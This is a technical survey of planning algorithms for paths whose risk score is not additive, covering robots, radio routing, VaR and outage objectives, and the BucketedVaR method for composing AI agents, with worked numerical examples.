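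Xiao and colleagues say optimal substructure is lost both because the formula is not a sum and because risk depends on history. Only the dependence on history matters. If each location had a fixed risk, adding the same step to two partial paths would multiply their survival chances by the same number, so their order would not change.

Suppose instead that a robot can reach a junction from the west with a risk of 0.10 or from the south with a risk of 0.12, and then has to go north. From the west it must turn sharply, which has a risk of 0.05, while from the south it goes straight on, with a risk of 0.01. The total risk is 0.145 from the west and about 0.129 from the south, so the path from the south is safer even though its first step is riskier.

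Xiao and colleagues' planner keeps a separate label for each direction from which the robot can enter a location, so a location with four neighbours has up to four labels. Each label holds the lowest risk found for arriving from that direction and a link to the label before it. As in Dijkstra's algorithm, the planner extends the unprocessed label with the lowest risk. It computes the risk of the whole path to each neighbour and updates the neighbour's label for that direction if the new path is safer. At the end, it picks the direction with the lowest risk at the goal.

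This finds the path with the lowest risk if every hazard depends only on the current location and the two before it. Two paths that enter a location from the same neighbour then face the same risks afterwards, so the safer one stays at least as safe. This isn't guaranteed when hazards depend on more of the path. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to enter a muddy area and can reach it either through another muddy area or by a longer, clean route. The route through the first muddy area may be the safest way to a clean spot between the two, because dirty wheels do little harm on clean ground. The planner then drops the clean route, even though it is safer overall because a robot with dirty wheels may get stuck in the second muddy area.

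Looking further back takes more computation. If each location has C neighbours, looking back n steps requires C^(n−1) labels per location. With four neighbours, that is 16 labels for three steps and 262,144 for ten. Considering the whole path would guarantee the best answer for every hazard, but Xiao and colleagues describe the computation as intractable.

Xiao and colleagues tested their risk estimates by flying a tethered drone in a staircase, ten times along each of two planned paths. The estimated risks were 0.714 and 0.575, and the drone failed eight times on the first path and six times on the second, which they consider a close match. But ten flights per path leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate is about 44% to 97% on the first path and about 26% to 88% on the second. The paths also led to different viewpoints, so the flights did not test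 whether the planner picks the safer of two routes to the same place. Adding the step risks is a poor substitute for the formula, because on the first path they add up to 1.18, which cannot be a probability.

### Consecutive time in a risk zone

A planner for the robot with muddy wheels could record the amount of mud instead of the last ten locations, because the mud is the only part of the history that matters. *Efficient motion planning for problems lacking optimal substructure* (Salzman, Hou and Srinivasa, 2017) takes this approach for risk zones in which a long unbroken stay is much worse than several short ones. One of its examples is a robot that moves between hiding places while someone is looking for it.

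The robot moves at constant speed. Time outside the zones adds its duration to the plan's cost, and an unbroken stay of length t inside a zone adds e^t − 1. Because t resets to zero when the robot leaves, two separate stays of length 1 add about 3.44 in total, while a single stay of length 2 adds about 6.39.

In their example, a robot can reach a point y inside a zone by entering at x₁ or at x₂. The goal in this comparison is z, which lies 0.5 further inside.

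| Entry point | Time outside | Time in zone at y | Cost at y | Cost at z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.98 | 6.89 |
| x₂ | 3 | 1 | 4.72 | 6.48 |

The stretch from y to z has a cost of 2.91 for a robot that entered the zone at x₁ but only 1.76 for one that entered at x₂, because the second has spent less time there. The lowest-cost path to z therefore goes through x₂, even though entering at x₁ gives a lower cost to reach y.

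Here, one label dominates another if neither its cost nor its current stay in the zone is greater. Outside the zones, the current stay is always zero, so each node needs only its lowest-cost label. Inside a zone, a node needs at most one label for each point where the robot could have entered. Among paths that entered at the same point, the one with the lowest total cost reached that point at the lowest cost and took the shortest route from there, so it also has the shortest stay.

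Salzman and colleagues present two exact algorithms for a given graph. The incremental algorithm is Dijkstra's algorithm with these extra labels, and it takes O(b n log n + b m) time if edges cross the zone borders at b points. The other algorithm first computes the fastest crossing between every two border points, then replaces the inside of each zone with direct edges that have those costs. This makes the total cost an ordinary sum of edge costs, so the standard Dijkstra algorithm works.

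The average running times over 50 runs, in seconds, were as follows.

| Problem | Shortest path, ignoring risk | Incremental | Crossings in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sea map | 0.03 | 0.11 | 204 |
| Second sea map | 0.06 | 0.31 | 207 |
| Robot arm | 0.113 | 0.003 | ran out of memory |

The sea maps are grids of 201 by 201 points, with the open sea as the risk zone. On these maps, an incremental search that accounts for risk took roughly four to five times as long as a shortest-path search. Calculating the crossings in advance was far slower because it included many that the search never needed. The robot arm carries a bottle for a user in a wheelchair, and its risk zone is the set of positions where the user cannot see the bottle. Here the incremental search was faster than the shortest-path search because the high penalty steered it away from a large zone and towards a narrow passage.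 Salzman and colleagues had checked every edge for collisions and risk zones beforehand. These checks are often the slowest part of motion planning, so a robot that had to do them during the search would take longer.

### How many labels the planner has to keep

The general remedy is to keep every partial plan that might still lead to the best one. *Search for Choquet-optimal paths under uncertainty* (2012) states that when plans are compared by cost vectors, every beginning of a non-dominated plan is non-dominated among the partial plans that end at the same node. A planner can therefore build all non-dominated plans from non-dominated beginnings and apply the actual score only at the goal.

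The difficulty is giving a label enough information to predict the effect of any further step, and ensuring that a dominated plan can never win. The edge count and the largest weight meet this requirement, as do the cost so far and the length of the current stay in a zone. No direction of arrival is better than another, so the robot planner compares only labels with the same direction. The quantum search has no such short summary, so it keeps whole routes. Quantiles of random losses can also cause reversals, and a label may then have to hold a whole probability distribution.

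In computer networks, the extra labels take up memory in every router. *Choosing optimal parameters for a distributed multi-constrained QoS routing* (2023) describes a protocol that restores order preservation by leaving some pairs of routes unranked. The routing tables grow because routers can no longer store just one route for each destination.

In the worst case, the number of labels grows exponentially with the number of stages. Suppose a plan has ten stages, numbered 0 to 9, and at stage i the planner can accept either 2^i minutes of delay or 2^i euros of expense. Each of the 1,024 plans has a different delay, and its minutes of delay and euros of expense add up to 1,023. No plan is better than another on both, so the planner has to keep all of them. With thirty stages there would be more than a billion.

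If one of the two quantities is the worst step and the other is an ordinary sum, a node needs at most one label for each distinct step loss, as with short and wide paths. Someone who wants the plan with the lowest sum among those with the smallest worst-step loss can therefore find it without an exponential search.

The length of the plans can also be a problem. *Label Correcting Algorithms for the Multiobjective Temporal Shortest Path Problem* (2026) studies networks whose connections exist only at certain times, and gives an example where some non-dominated results come only from exponentially long paths. In general, no limit on the length of such paths is known in advance, so the paper also defines a version of the problem with a fixed maximum length.

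Practical cases may be much easier. *An Efficient Algorithm for Finding Sets of Optimal Routes* (2020) assumes that most nodes have few non-dominated paths, and cites earlier work to support this. In a road network, for example, the shortest route is usually among the fastest. The assumption is reasonable when the quantities rise and fall together, but less safe when they conflict, as in a quantum network, where dividing a route into more links makes it faster but noisier.

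A common way to avoid multiple labels is to minimise a weighted sum of the quantities with ordinary dynamic programming, but this can miss the plan someone needs. Suppose three plans have delay and expense of (0, 10), (10, 0) and (6, 6), and both quantities must stay below 7. Only the third plan qualifies, but any positive weights give one of the other two a lower total. Approximation is often a better compromise. Salzman and colleagues cite a method that comes within any chosen percentage of the non-dominated results in polynomial time, even for some scores that are not sums. Such methods save work by treating nearly equal labels as the same.

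## The chance that any step exceeds a limit

When step losses are random, the planner can fix a limit ℓ and minimise the outage probability, which is the chance that any step's loss exceeds ℓ. If the steps' losses are independent, ordinary dynamic programming does this exactly. Alternatively, the planner can fix the probability and minimise the value at risk (VaR) of the worst step. The dynamic programming recursion fails for this second problem, although it looks almost identical to the first.

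### Outage as a shortest path

Let F_e(ℓ) be the chance that step e has a loss of at most ℓ. As a function of ℓ, this is the step's distribution function. If the losses are independent, the chance that every step of a plan P stays within the limit is a product:

Pr(every loss ≤ ℓ) = ∏_{e in P} F_e(ℓ).

The outage probability is 1 minus this product. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the plan with the lowest outage probability has the smallest total weight, where the weight of each step e is −ln F_e(ℓ). A step that never exceeds the limit has a weight of 0. The planner can delete any step that always exceeds the limit, because its weight is infinite. No weight is negative, so Dijkstra's algorithm for sums works without changes, even on a graph with cycles.

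This score counts every step that might go wrong, unlike the worst-step score. Suppose one plan has ten steps that each exceed the limit with probability 0.02, and another has one step that exceeds it with probability 0.05 and nine that never do. The first plan has the smaller maximum, 0.02 against 0.05, but its weights sum to 0.202, while the second plan's sum to 0.051. The outage probability is 18.3% for the first plan and 5% for the second.

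The logarithms are convenient but not necessary. Daggitt and Griffin list "most reliable paths" alongside shortest and widest paths as a standard routing problem. The router multiplies the probabilities along each path and keeps the path with the larger product. One label per node is enough, as it would be for the robot paths above if each location had a fixed risk.

When failures are rare, −ln(1 − p) is close to p, so minimising the sum of the failure probabilities usually gives the same plan. The plans can differ when failures are common. A single step with a 30% chance of failure has a lower sum than two steps with 16% each, but the chance that at least one of the two steps fails is 29.4%.

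Independence also reduces the number of trial runs needed, because one batch of runs for a step serves every plan that uses it. Any errors in the estimated failure rates carry over to the weights. If a step stays within the limit in all 100 runs, its estimated weight is 0, yet the data are compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%. Ten steps with that failure rate would have an outage probability of 26%, but the algorithm would calculate it as zero. The algorithm also tends to pick steps whose risk the runs underestimated by chance, so a new batch of runs on the chosen plan is a sensible check.

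### Where the term comes from

In communications engineering, "outage" means that a link temporarily cannot do its job. Foschini and Salz (1983), in *Digital Communications Over Fading Radio Channels*, name deep fading as a major cause of outage in digital radio links on the ground. Fading is a loss of signal strength that varies over time. Because fading changes slowly compared with the signal, they treated the link's capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry data reliably, as a random quantity. They then estimated the highest rate that each transmission technique could achieve for a given outage objective. Ozarow, Shamai and Wyner (1994), in *Information theoretic considerations for cellular mobile radio*, derived upper bounds on reliable rates for mobile links when the receiver has limited time to decode a message.

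Khandani (2004), in *Cooperative Routing in Wireless Networks*, applied the idea to whole routes. A link is in outage when its capacity is below the transmission rate. In this report's terms, the loss of a step is minus the link's capacity, and the limit is minus the rate. Khandani assumes that links fade independently and follow Rayleigh fading, a common model for signals that reach the receiver along many reflected paths. The chance that a link of length d works is exp(−d^k/snr), where snr is the transmission power relative to the noise, scaled to the chosen rate, and k is usually between 2 and 4. The weight of the link is therefore d^k/snr. If all nodes transmit at the same power, the most reliable route has the smallest sum of d^k, and a shortest-path algorithm finds it in O(N²) time for N nodes.

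The weights change if the nodes share a fixed total power. Khandani shows that each link on a route should then get power in proportion to √(d^k), and that the best route minimises the sum of √(d^k) instead. Suppose k = 2 and a message can travel over one hop of length 10 or two hops of length 6 each.

| Route | Outage with a power of 1,000 per link | Outage with a total power of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
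| One hop of 10 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Two hops of 6 | 6.9% | 13.4% |

With a fixed power per link, an extra hop adds power, so short hops are attractive. With a shared total, any power given to the relay leaves less for the sender. Both versions are shortest-path problems, but a planner who used one version's weights for the other would choose the wrong route here. The weights for a shared total also give the route that needs the least total power for a required reliability. *Energy-Efficient Routing in Wireless Networks in the Presence of Jamming* (2014) studies the similar problem of finding the route that uses the least energy while keeping its outage probability below a limit.

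Routers can do the calculation without a central planner. *Wireless Channel-Aware Ad Hoc Cross-Layer Protocol with Multi-Route Path Selection Diversity* (Park, Andrews and Nettles, 2003) adapts a protocol in which the sender floods the network with requests for a route. In the adapted version, each request carries the outage probability of its path so far, which is the label in the dynamic programme, and each node updates it to include the latest link. Nodes in the original protocol discard every copy of a request after the first, but here they forward a later copy if its outage probability is lower.

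The product is the right score only when the planner has to choose a path before knowing how the links have faded. *Optimal Routing for Multi-user Multi-hop Relay Networks via Dynamic Programming* (2022) describes a network whose central controller can choose the path according to the current strength of each link. For a single user, the best path is the one whose weakest link is strongest, which is the worst-step problem with known losses. This choice also minimises the outage probability over time, because whenever the chosen path's weakest link is too weak, every other path is in outage as well. "Minimum-outage routing" can therefore mean either algorithm, depending on whether the planner knows the current link strengths.

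### Fixing the probability instead of the limit

Foschini and Salz started from an outage objective and looked for the highest rate. The equivalent here is to fix α and look for the plan whose worst step has the lowest VaR. The obvious recursion would store the lowest VaR at each node and extend only the partial plan that achieves it.

That recursion can return the wrong plan. Let α = 0.10, and suppose there are two ways to reach a junction. Step A has a loss of 2 with probability 0.92 and 10 otherwise. Step B always has a loss of 3. From the junction, every plan continues with step C, whose loss is independent of A's and is 0 with probability 0.95 and 10 otherwise.

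| Partial or complete plan | Worst step | VaR at level 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 with probability 0.92, otherwise 10 | 2 |
| B | always 3 | 3 |
| A, then C | 2 with probability 0.874, otherwise 10 | 10 |
| B, then C | 3 with probability 0.95, otherwise 10 | 3 |

At the junction, A has the lower VaR, so the recursion drops B. But A followed by C has a VaR of 10, while B followed by C has a VaR of 3.

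The VaR at the junction leaves out how much of the allowed 10% each beginning has already used. A has an 8% chance of a loss of 10, and B has no chance of one. C then adds a 5% chance of a loss of 10, which takes the total above 10% after A but not after B.

Storing the whole distribution of the worst loss so far in each label would prevent the mistake. One beginning would dominate another if it had at least as high a chance of staying within ℓ for every value of ℓ. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A is more likely to stay within 2 (0.92 against 0) and B is more likely to stay within 3 (1 against 0.92). The planner would therefore have to keep both. On a large graph, the number of labels could become unmanageable.

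### Searching for the lowest limit

The method below avoids storing distributions. It is derived here, not taken from a published algorithm for paths, but it only combines the shortest-path calculation with the threshold search for known losses.

By the definition of VaR, the worst step of a plan has a VaR of at most ℓ exactly when the plan stays within ℓ with probability at least 1 − α. For independent steps, this means that

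∑_{e in P} −ln F_e(ℓ) ≤ −ln(1 − α).

So some plan has a VaR of at most ℓ exactly when the shortest path under the weights for ℓ has a total of at most −ln(1 − α). Raising ℓ can only raise each F_e(ℓ), so it can only lower the weights and the length of the shortest path. If the test succeeds at one limit, it also succeeds at every higher limit. The planner can therefore use binary search:

1. List all the values that any step loss can take, in increasing order.
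2. Pick the middle value as ℓ and give each step the weight −ln F_e(ℓ).
3. Find the shortest path from the start to the goal.
4. If its total is at most −ln(1 − α), keep the path and continue with the lower values. Otherwise, continue with the higher ones.

The last path kept has the lowest possible VaR. With a thousand different loss values, the search takes about ten shortest-path calculations. If the losses vary continuously, the planner can repeatedly halve an interval of limits, and the VaR of the path it finds exceeds the lowest possible VaR by no more than the width of the final interval.

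In the example, the bound is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105, and the possible losses are 0, 2, 3 and 10. At ℓ = 2, the total for the plan through A is 0.083 + 0.051 ≈ 0.135, which exceeds the bound, and the total for the plan through B is infinite because B always exceeds 2. At ℓ = 3, the total through A is still 0.135, but the total through B is 0 + 0.051 = 0.051, which is within the bound. The lowest VaR is therefore 3, and the search returns B followed by C.

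The recursion works at each limit because the planner compares beginnings at the same ℓ. A is the better way to reach the junction at ℓ = 2, and B is better at ℓ = 3. The VaR recursion failed because it compared the two beginnings at different limits.

Running the shortest-path calculation at every possible loss value, instead of searching, gives the best plan for every α at once.

| Limit ℓ | Best plan | Outage probability |
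|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 100% |
| 2 | A, then C | 12.6% |
| 3 | B, then C | 5% |
| 10 | either | 0% |

For someone who accepts a 15% chance of exceeding the limit, A is better, with a VaR of 2. At any α from 5% up to 12.6%, B is better. Below 5%, the plans tie with a VaR of 10, although B has the lower chance of a loss of 10. Such a table is often more useful than a single answer, because people may find it hard to choose α before they know how much a stricter value would raise the VaR.

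The closest published work is on spanning trees and transport plans. *Chance-Constrained Programming Models and Approximations for General Stochastic Bottleneck Spanning Tree Problems* is about finding a tree that connects all the nodes when the edge weights are random and independent. The aim is to minimise a threshold that the largest weight may exceed with at most a given probability. Ishii and Shiode (1995) studied a version of the tree problem in which the probability level is also chosen. Ge, Chen and Ishii (2012), in *Chance constrained bottleneck transportation problem with preference of routes*, set a target for the longest delivery time in a transport plan in the same way.

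The derivation above also works for trees if a minimum spanning tree replaces the shortest path. The problem in the first of these papers is harder because it also requires the smallest edge weight to stay above a fixed value with a given probability. This requirement adds a second sum with its own bound, and the paper reformulates the problem as a mixed-integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers.

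If step losses are dependent, the search can choose the wrong plan. Suppose one plan has two steps that each exceed the limit with probability 6%, but always together, because both fail in the same strong wind. The plan's true outage probability is 6%, but the product formula gives 11.6%. A second plan with two independent steps at 4% each has an outage probability of 7.8%. The search would choose the second plan, although the first is safer. The union bound never underestimates the outage probability, but it would also rank these two plans in the wrong order.

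### Policies in a known Markov model

The independence assumption is unnecessary if the planner has a model of how the steps depend on each other. In a Markov model, the probabilities of the next state and of the step loss depend only on the current state and the chosen action. Let V(s) be the highest probability, over all policies, of reaching the goal from state s with every remaining step within ℓ. Then V is 1 at the goal, and elsewhere

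V(s) = max over actions a of ∑_{s′} Pr(s′ | s, a) · q(s, a, s′) · V(s′),

where q(s, a, s′) is the chance that the loss of a move from s to s′ stays within ℓ. If the move determines the loss, q is 1 or 0.

The planner doesn't need to record earlier losses. If one of them exceeded the limit, the attempt has already failed, and if none did, their exact sizes don't affect whether the remaining steps succeed. The state must include any other information about the past that helps predict future losses.

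For example, suppose the wind stays calm for a whole drone flight with probability 0.8 and is strong otherwise. The drone finds out which after the first leg, and then chooses between an exposed and a sheltered second leg. These are the chances of staying within the limit:

| Leg | Calm | Strong wind |
|---|---|---|
| First leg | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Second leg, exposed | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Second leg, sheltered | 0.95 | 0.95 |

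The recursion starts at the end. After the first leg, the best choice in calm air is the exposed leg (V = 0.99), and in strong wind it is the sheltered leg (V = 0.95). The value at the start is therefore 0.8 × 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.80 × 0.95 ≈ 0.936. The best fixed plan always takes the sheltered leg and succeeds with probability 0.904. Always taking the exposed leg succeeds with probability 0.880. Multiplying that plan's average success rates for the two legs gives only 0.868, which is too low because both legs are more likely to fail in the same wind.

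The recursion works here because the state includes the wind. If a hidden fault made both legs dangerous and the model had no variable for it, the recursion would be as wrong as the product formula. If the model included the wind but the drone couldn't observe it directly, the state would have to contain the probability of strong wind given everything observed so far.

Cycles can allow incorrect solutions to the equation. If a robot can wait safely in one place, a value of 1 for that place satisfies the equation even if the goal is out of reach. The planner avoids this by starting with a value of 0 everywhere except the goal and applying the equation repeatedly. After n rounds, V(s) is the highest chance of success within n steps, and it rises towards the correct value as n grows. Waiting one more step may still have the same value as moving on, and a robot that always chose to wait when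 the values were tied would never reach the goal.

The search over ℓ also works for policies. A higher limit can't reduce the best chance of success, so the lowest VaR that any policy can achieve is the smallest ℓ for which V at the start is at least 1 − α. This doesn't require independence either.

The radio protocol of Park and colleagues shows how much a planner can gain by reacting to current conditions. They compare three ways to send a packet: along one fixed route, along several fixed routes at once, or from node to node, with each node picking the next link after measuring the current strength of its options. They give formulas for a network whose links all have the same outage probability and fail independently. With 20 hops, two options at each node except the last, and a 1% outage probability per link, the single route loses 18.2% of packets, two simultaneous routes lose 3.3%,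 and the reactive method loses 1.2%. The reactive method also sends only one copy of the data, although it needs extra messages to measure the links. Most of its remaining losses come from the last hop, where the packet has only one available link.

### When failure cannot be ruled out

Maximising the probability of success can lead to policies that use a lot of time or resources, because a planner that puts safety strictly first will take any detour for the smallest gain in safety. Recent work addresses this problem in models with *dead-ends*, which are states from which the goal is unreachable, such as a crash. A limit on step losses fits the same framework if every step whose loss exceeds the limit leads to a dead-end.

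The usual alternative is to add a penalty for failure to the cost and minimise the average. *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends* (Roche, Watanabe and Chanel, 2026) gives an example in which this selects a policy that is less likely to reach the goal and costs more when it does. A safe policy always reaches the goal at a cost of 20. A risky one reaches it with probability 0.4 at a cost of 25, and otherwise fails early at a cost of 5. With a failure penalty of 10, the risky policy's average cost is 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 15 = 19, which is lower than the safe policy's because each failure costs only 15, even with the penalty. A penalty above about 11.7 would reverse the choice here, but the right penalty differs from problem to problem.

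Roche and colleagues instead let the operator set a minimum probability of success. Among the policies that meet this minimum, their planner finds the one with the lowest average cost, counting only successful attempts. They reason that if a firefighting drone crashes after ten seconds, those ten seconds of flight did nothing to put out the fire.

With this objective, the best action can depend on the cost so far as well as on the current state. In one example, a cautious action costs 5 and reaches the goal with probability 0.1, but otherwise leaves the state unchanged. A bold action costs 1 and reaches the goal with probability 0.6, but otherwise leads to a dead end. Suppose the operator requires a 64% chance of success. Trying the cautious action once and then switching to the bold one succeeds with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64, at an average cost of about 5.8 when it succeeds. A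 policy that ignores the past must choose between the actions with the same probabilities every time, and at the same success rate its average cost when it succeeds is about 6.1.

The planner therefore adds the accumulated cost to the state on which its decisions depend. Adding a summary of the past to the state is called state augmentation. Tracking the cost this way requires whole-number costs and a fixed maximum budget, and the number of states grows in proportion to that budget. In one test problem, the number of states rose from 1,302 to about 103,000. The planner still solved every test problem in under five seconds.

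Roche and colleagues tested the methods on nine versions of a driving problem, in which a car may get a flat tyre far from a spare, and seven versions of a river crossing above a waterfall. They measured how much each method reduced the cost of successful attempts compared with the safest policy, averaged over 20 required success rates.

| Problem | Penalty method with the same success requirement | Roche and colleagues |
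|---|---|---|
| Driving | 0–7% | 10–23% |
| River | 0–40% | 23–50% |

These averages include success rates that few operators would accept. In one driving problem, the safest policy always arrives and has a cost of 47.1. The new method can lower this to 28.4, but only with a 2% chance of arriving. Roche and colleagues acknowledge that neither older method is designed to minimise the cost of successful attempts, so the comparison favours the new one. The new method's more practical advantage is that the operator gets roughly the success rate requested. In the same driving problem, the penalty method with a penalty of 50 returned a policy that succeeded about 94% of the time when only 15% was required.

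The best solution may be to choose at random, once before the mission starts, between two policies, one that falls short of the required success rate and one that exceeds it. The requirement then holds on average over many missions, but a mission that draws the riskier policy has a lower chance of success than the operator asked for. An operator who needs the guarantee on every mission should rule out such mixtures and accept a higher cost.

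## Fixed sequences of AI agents: an algorithm for the tail of the worst step

To find the plan whose worst step has the lowest VaR, a planner has to know how likely each step is to stay within any given limit. When the steps are AI agents, the planner doesn't know these probabilities in advance and generally has to estimate them by running each agent many times. An agent's behaviour may also depend on where the previous agent left off. In a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, Shabadi and Alur presented BucketedVaR, an algorithm they designed for this situation. They note that methods for assembling agents automatically usually maximise the chance that the whole task succeeds, without considering risk.

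### The agent graph

An agent graph is a directed graph without cycles in which each edge is an agent that does one subtask. Each path from the start node to the goal node is a feasible sequence of agents. The formal definition adds four things:

- Each node v has a set X_v of possible inputs, such as the positions a drone can occupy in one room.
- Each edge from u to v has an agent, which takes an input from X_u and returns a trace and an output in X_v.
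- Each edge has a loss function, which turns the trace into a number.
- The start node has a probability distribution over its inputs.

The trace records how the agent did its subtask. A robot's trace is its trajectory, and a language model's trace is everything it writes before its final answer, including any web searches or code it runs. The output becomes the next agent's input. Traces and outputs can vary from run to run because the agent or its environment may be random.

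Computing the loss from the trace separates risk from accuracy. A language model that sends a private record to a search engine and then answers correctly has completed its subtask, but it should have a high loss if the requirement is privacy. The definition has no separate outcome for an agent that fails outright, because every output must be a valid input for the next agent, so the designer has to express failure as a high loss. In the room-navigation tests of Shabadi and Alur, an agent that reaches its target and avoids the obstacles has a loss of at most zero, so a positive loss means it failed.

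If the agents on a path have losses R₁, …, R_m, the path's loss is the largest of them. The aim is to find the path with the lowest VaR_α[max(R₁, …, R_m)]. Shabadi and Alur also consider CVaR, which they approximate by averaging VaR estimates the algorithm produces as it runs.

The planner only needs to be able to run each agent on an input and observe the trace and the output. It doesn't need a formula for their distribution or access to the agent's internal workings.

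### Dividing the risk budget

BucketedVaR relies on the ceiling for a path's VaR that comes from dividing the risk budget α among its steps. If the shares α₁, …, α_m add up to α, then

VaR_α[max(R₁, …, R_m)] ≤ max_i VaR_{α_i}[R_i].

To prove this, let q be the right-hand side. By the definition of VaR, R_i exceeds VaR_{α_i}[R_i] with probability at most α_i. Since q is at least as large as VaR_{α_i}[R_i], the probability that R_i exceeds q is also at most α_i. By the union bound, the probability that any step exceeds q is at most α₁ + … + α_m = α. No step exceeds q with probability at least 1 − α, so the path's VaR at level α is at most q.

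The proof doesn't need independent losses or exact quantiles. In their slides on the same work, *Risk-Aware Agent Compositions*, Shabadi and Alur state the inequality for any values V_i such that the loss at step i stays below V_i with probability at least 1 − α_i. A planner that already has a proven limit on one agent's loss could therefore use that limit instead of an estimate.

As in the earlier two-step plan, an uneven split can give a lower ceiling than an even one. Suppose the first step's loss exceeds x with probability e^(−x) and the second's with probability e^(−2x), and α is 0.10. An even split gives VaRs of 3.00 and 1.50, so the ceiling is 3.00. Moving some of the second step's share to the first lowers the first step's VaR, and the ceiling with it. Giving 0.0916 to the first step and 0.0084 to the second brings both VaRs to 2.39, and no other split has a lower ceiling. If the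 two losses are independent, the path's actual VaR is 2.38, so the lowest ceiling is only about 0.01 too high.

### The algorithm, line by line

BucketedVaR chooses the path and the split together. It allows only shares that are whole multiples of α/d, where the user picks d, and it runs each agent n times whenever it needs an estimate.

1. Divide α into d equal portions. Give every node d + 1 labels, one for each number of portions, from 0 to d, that a partial plan may have used by the time it gets there.
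2. Set the value of every label at the start node to minus infinity. Draw n inputs from the starting distribution and store them with these labels.
3. Visit the other nodes in an order that puts each one after all its predecessors. At node v, take each number of portions k from 0 to d in turn, and set the value of that label to plus infinity.
4. Choose a predecessor u and a number j no larger than k. Run the agent from u to v once on each of the n inputs stored with u's label for j portions. This produces n losses and n outputs.
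5. Give the remaining k − j portions to this agent. Its estimated VaR is the smallest sampled loss that at least a share 1 − (k − j)α/d of the runs stayed at or below.
6. Take the larger of this estimate and the value of u's label for j portions.
7. If the result is lower than the current value of v's label for k portions, replace that value, record the new route, and store the n outputs as inputs for later agents.
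8. After repeating steps 4 to 7 for every predecessor and every j, go on to the next label. At the end, return the value and the route in the goal's label for d portions.

With 10,000 runs, the estimated VaR for an agent with a share of 0.05 is the 9,500th lowest loss. For an agent with a share of 0, the estimate is the highest loss in any run. Its true VaR at level 0 is the highest loss that can occur, which the runs may have missed.

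If an agent's loss distribution does not depend on the route before it, one label at each node for each number of portions left is enough. Suppose two partial plans reach the same node with the same number of portions left. Any continuation has the same later VaRs for both plans, and taking the maximum with those VaRs cannot reverse the plans' order. The recursion therefore finds the best combination of path and split, among splits into whole portions.

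The stored outputs matter because an agent can behave differently from different starting points. A controller that usually takes over the drone in the middle of a room may let it graze the wall if the previous controller leaves it beside the door. The planner runs each agent on outputs from the stored route to measure its losses on that route.

### A run with two portions

The extra labels help in the earlier example, where A and B are two ways to reach a junction and step C follows. A has a loss of 2 with probability 0.92 and 10 otherwise, B always has a loss of 3, and C has a loss of 0 with probability 0.95 and 10 otherwise. Let α be 0.10 and d be 2, so each portion is 0.05. The values below are exact VaRs, which the algorithm's estimates would approach with many runs.

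| Share given to the step | VaR of A | VaR of B | VaR of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

A share of 0.10 covers A's 8% chance of a loss of 10, but a share of 0.05 does not. The junction's three labels are therefore 3 through B for both zero portions and one portion, and 2 through A for two portions.

At the goal, the algorithm tries each way of dividing the two portions between the beginning and C.

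| Portions used at the junction | Route and value there | Portions left for C | VaR of C | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B, 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | B, 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | A, 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

It correctly returns B followed by C, with a value of 3. A is still the best way to reach the junction for a plan that can use the whole budget getting there, but doing so leaves none for C.

Sampling would add some noise. C's loss is 0 with probability exactly 0.95, so in about half of all batches, slightly more than 5% of the losses would be 10, and one portion would not be enough to bring C's estimate down to 0. The final answer would still be 3, because the algorithm also tries giving C both portions.

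### How many portions to use

With too few portions, the algorithm can overestimate a path's risk. With d portions, at most d steps on a path can get one, and the algorithm scores every other step by its highest sampled loss. Suppose a path has ten independent steps, each with a 1% chance of a loss of 10 and otherwise a loss of 1. The worst loss on the path is 1 with probability 0.904, so the path's VaR at level 0.10 is 1. The algorithm can find that value with ten portions of 0.01, but with five portions of 0.02, at least five steps get none and the estimate is 10.

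The algorithm may have to round each step's share up to a whole number of portions, which wastes less than α/d per step. For a path of m steps, the rounded split is therefore at least as good as the best split of a smaller budget, α(1 − m/d). With eight steps, d = 100 portions and α = 0.10, the smaller budget is 0.092.

Very small portions are of little use without enough runs. When α is 0.10 and d is 100, one portion is 0.001, which covers the ten highest losses from 10,000 runs. With 500 runs, it covers half of one run, and the estimate is the same as with no portion.

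### A ceiling from a finite number of runs

The inequality applies to true VaRs, but the algorithm uses estimates. Theorem 1 states how far this can weaken the ceiling. Let q be the value that BucketedVaR returns, p the path it returns, |V| the number of nodes, and δ the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, q is at least as high as the (1 − α − γ)-quantile of the loss of path p, where

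γ = |V| √( ln(2(d + 1)²|V|²/δ) / (2n) ).

With high confidence, the true chance that some agent on the chosen path exceeds q is at most α + γ, and γ falls to zero as n grows.

The proof combines the union bound with a standard result, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. The inequality bounds the gap between the share of n randomly sampled losses that are at most x and the true probability that a loss is at most x. With probability at least 1 − 2e^(−2nε²), this gap is at most ε for all x at once.

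The algorithm uses at most |V|²(d + 1)² batches of runs. If each batch has a chance of at most δ divided by this number of having a larger gap, the union bound limits the chance of a larger gap in any batch to δ. Solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(2(d + 1)²|V|²/δ) / (2n) ).

If a step on the chosen path has a share of α_i, at least a fraction 1 − α_i of its sampled losses are at most q, so its true chance of exceeding q is at most α_i + ε. Over all the steps, these chances add up to at most α plus ε times the number of steps. A path has fewer steps than the graph has nodes, so the total is at most α + |V|ε = α + γ.

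The proof treats the runs in each batch as independent draws for their route. This assumption is slightly too favorable, because the algorithm keeps the outputs of the batch with the lowest estimate, which may be low by luck. If the outputs are related to the losses, the next agent starts from better inputs than it would normally receive.

### What the ceiling guarantees in practice

Shabadi and Alur's test graph with 16 rooms has 13 nodes. With 100 portions, 10,000 runs per batch and 95% confidence, the logarithm is ln(2 × 101² × 13² / 0.05) ≈ 18.05. So ε is √(18.05/20,000) ≈ 0.030, and γ is 13 × 0.030 ≈ 0.39.

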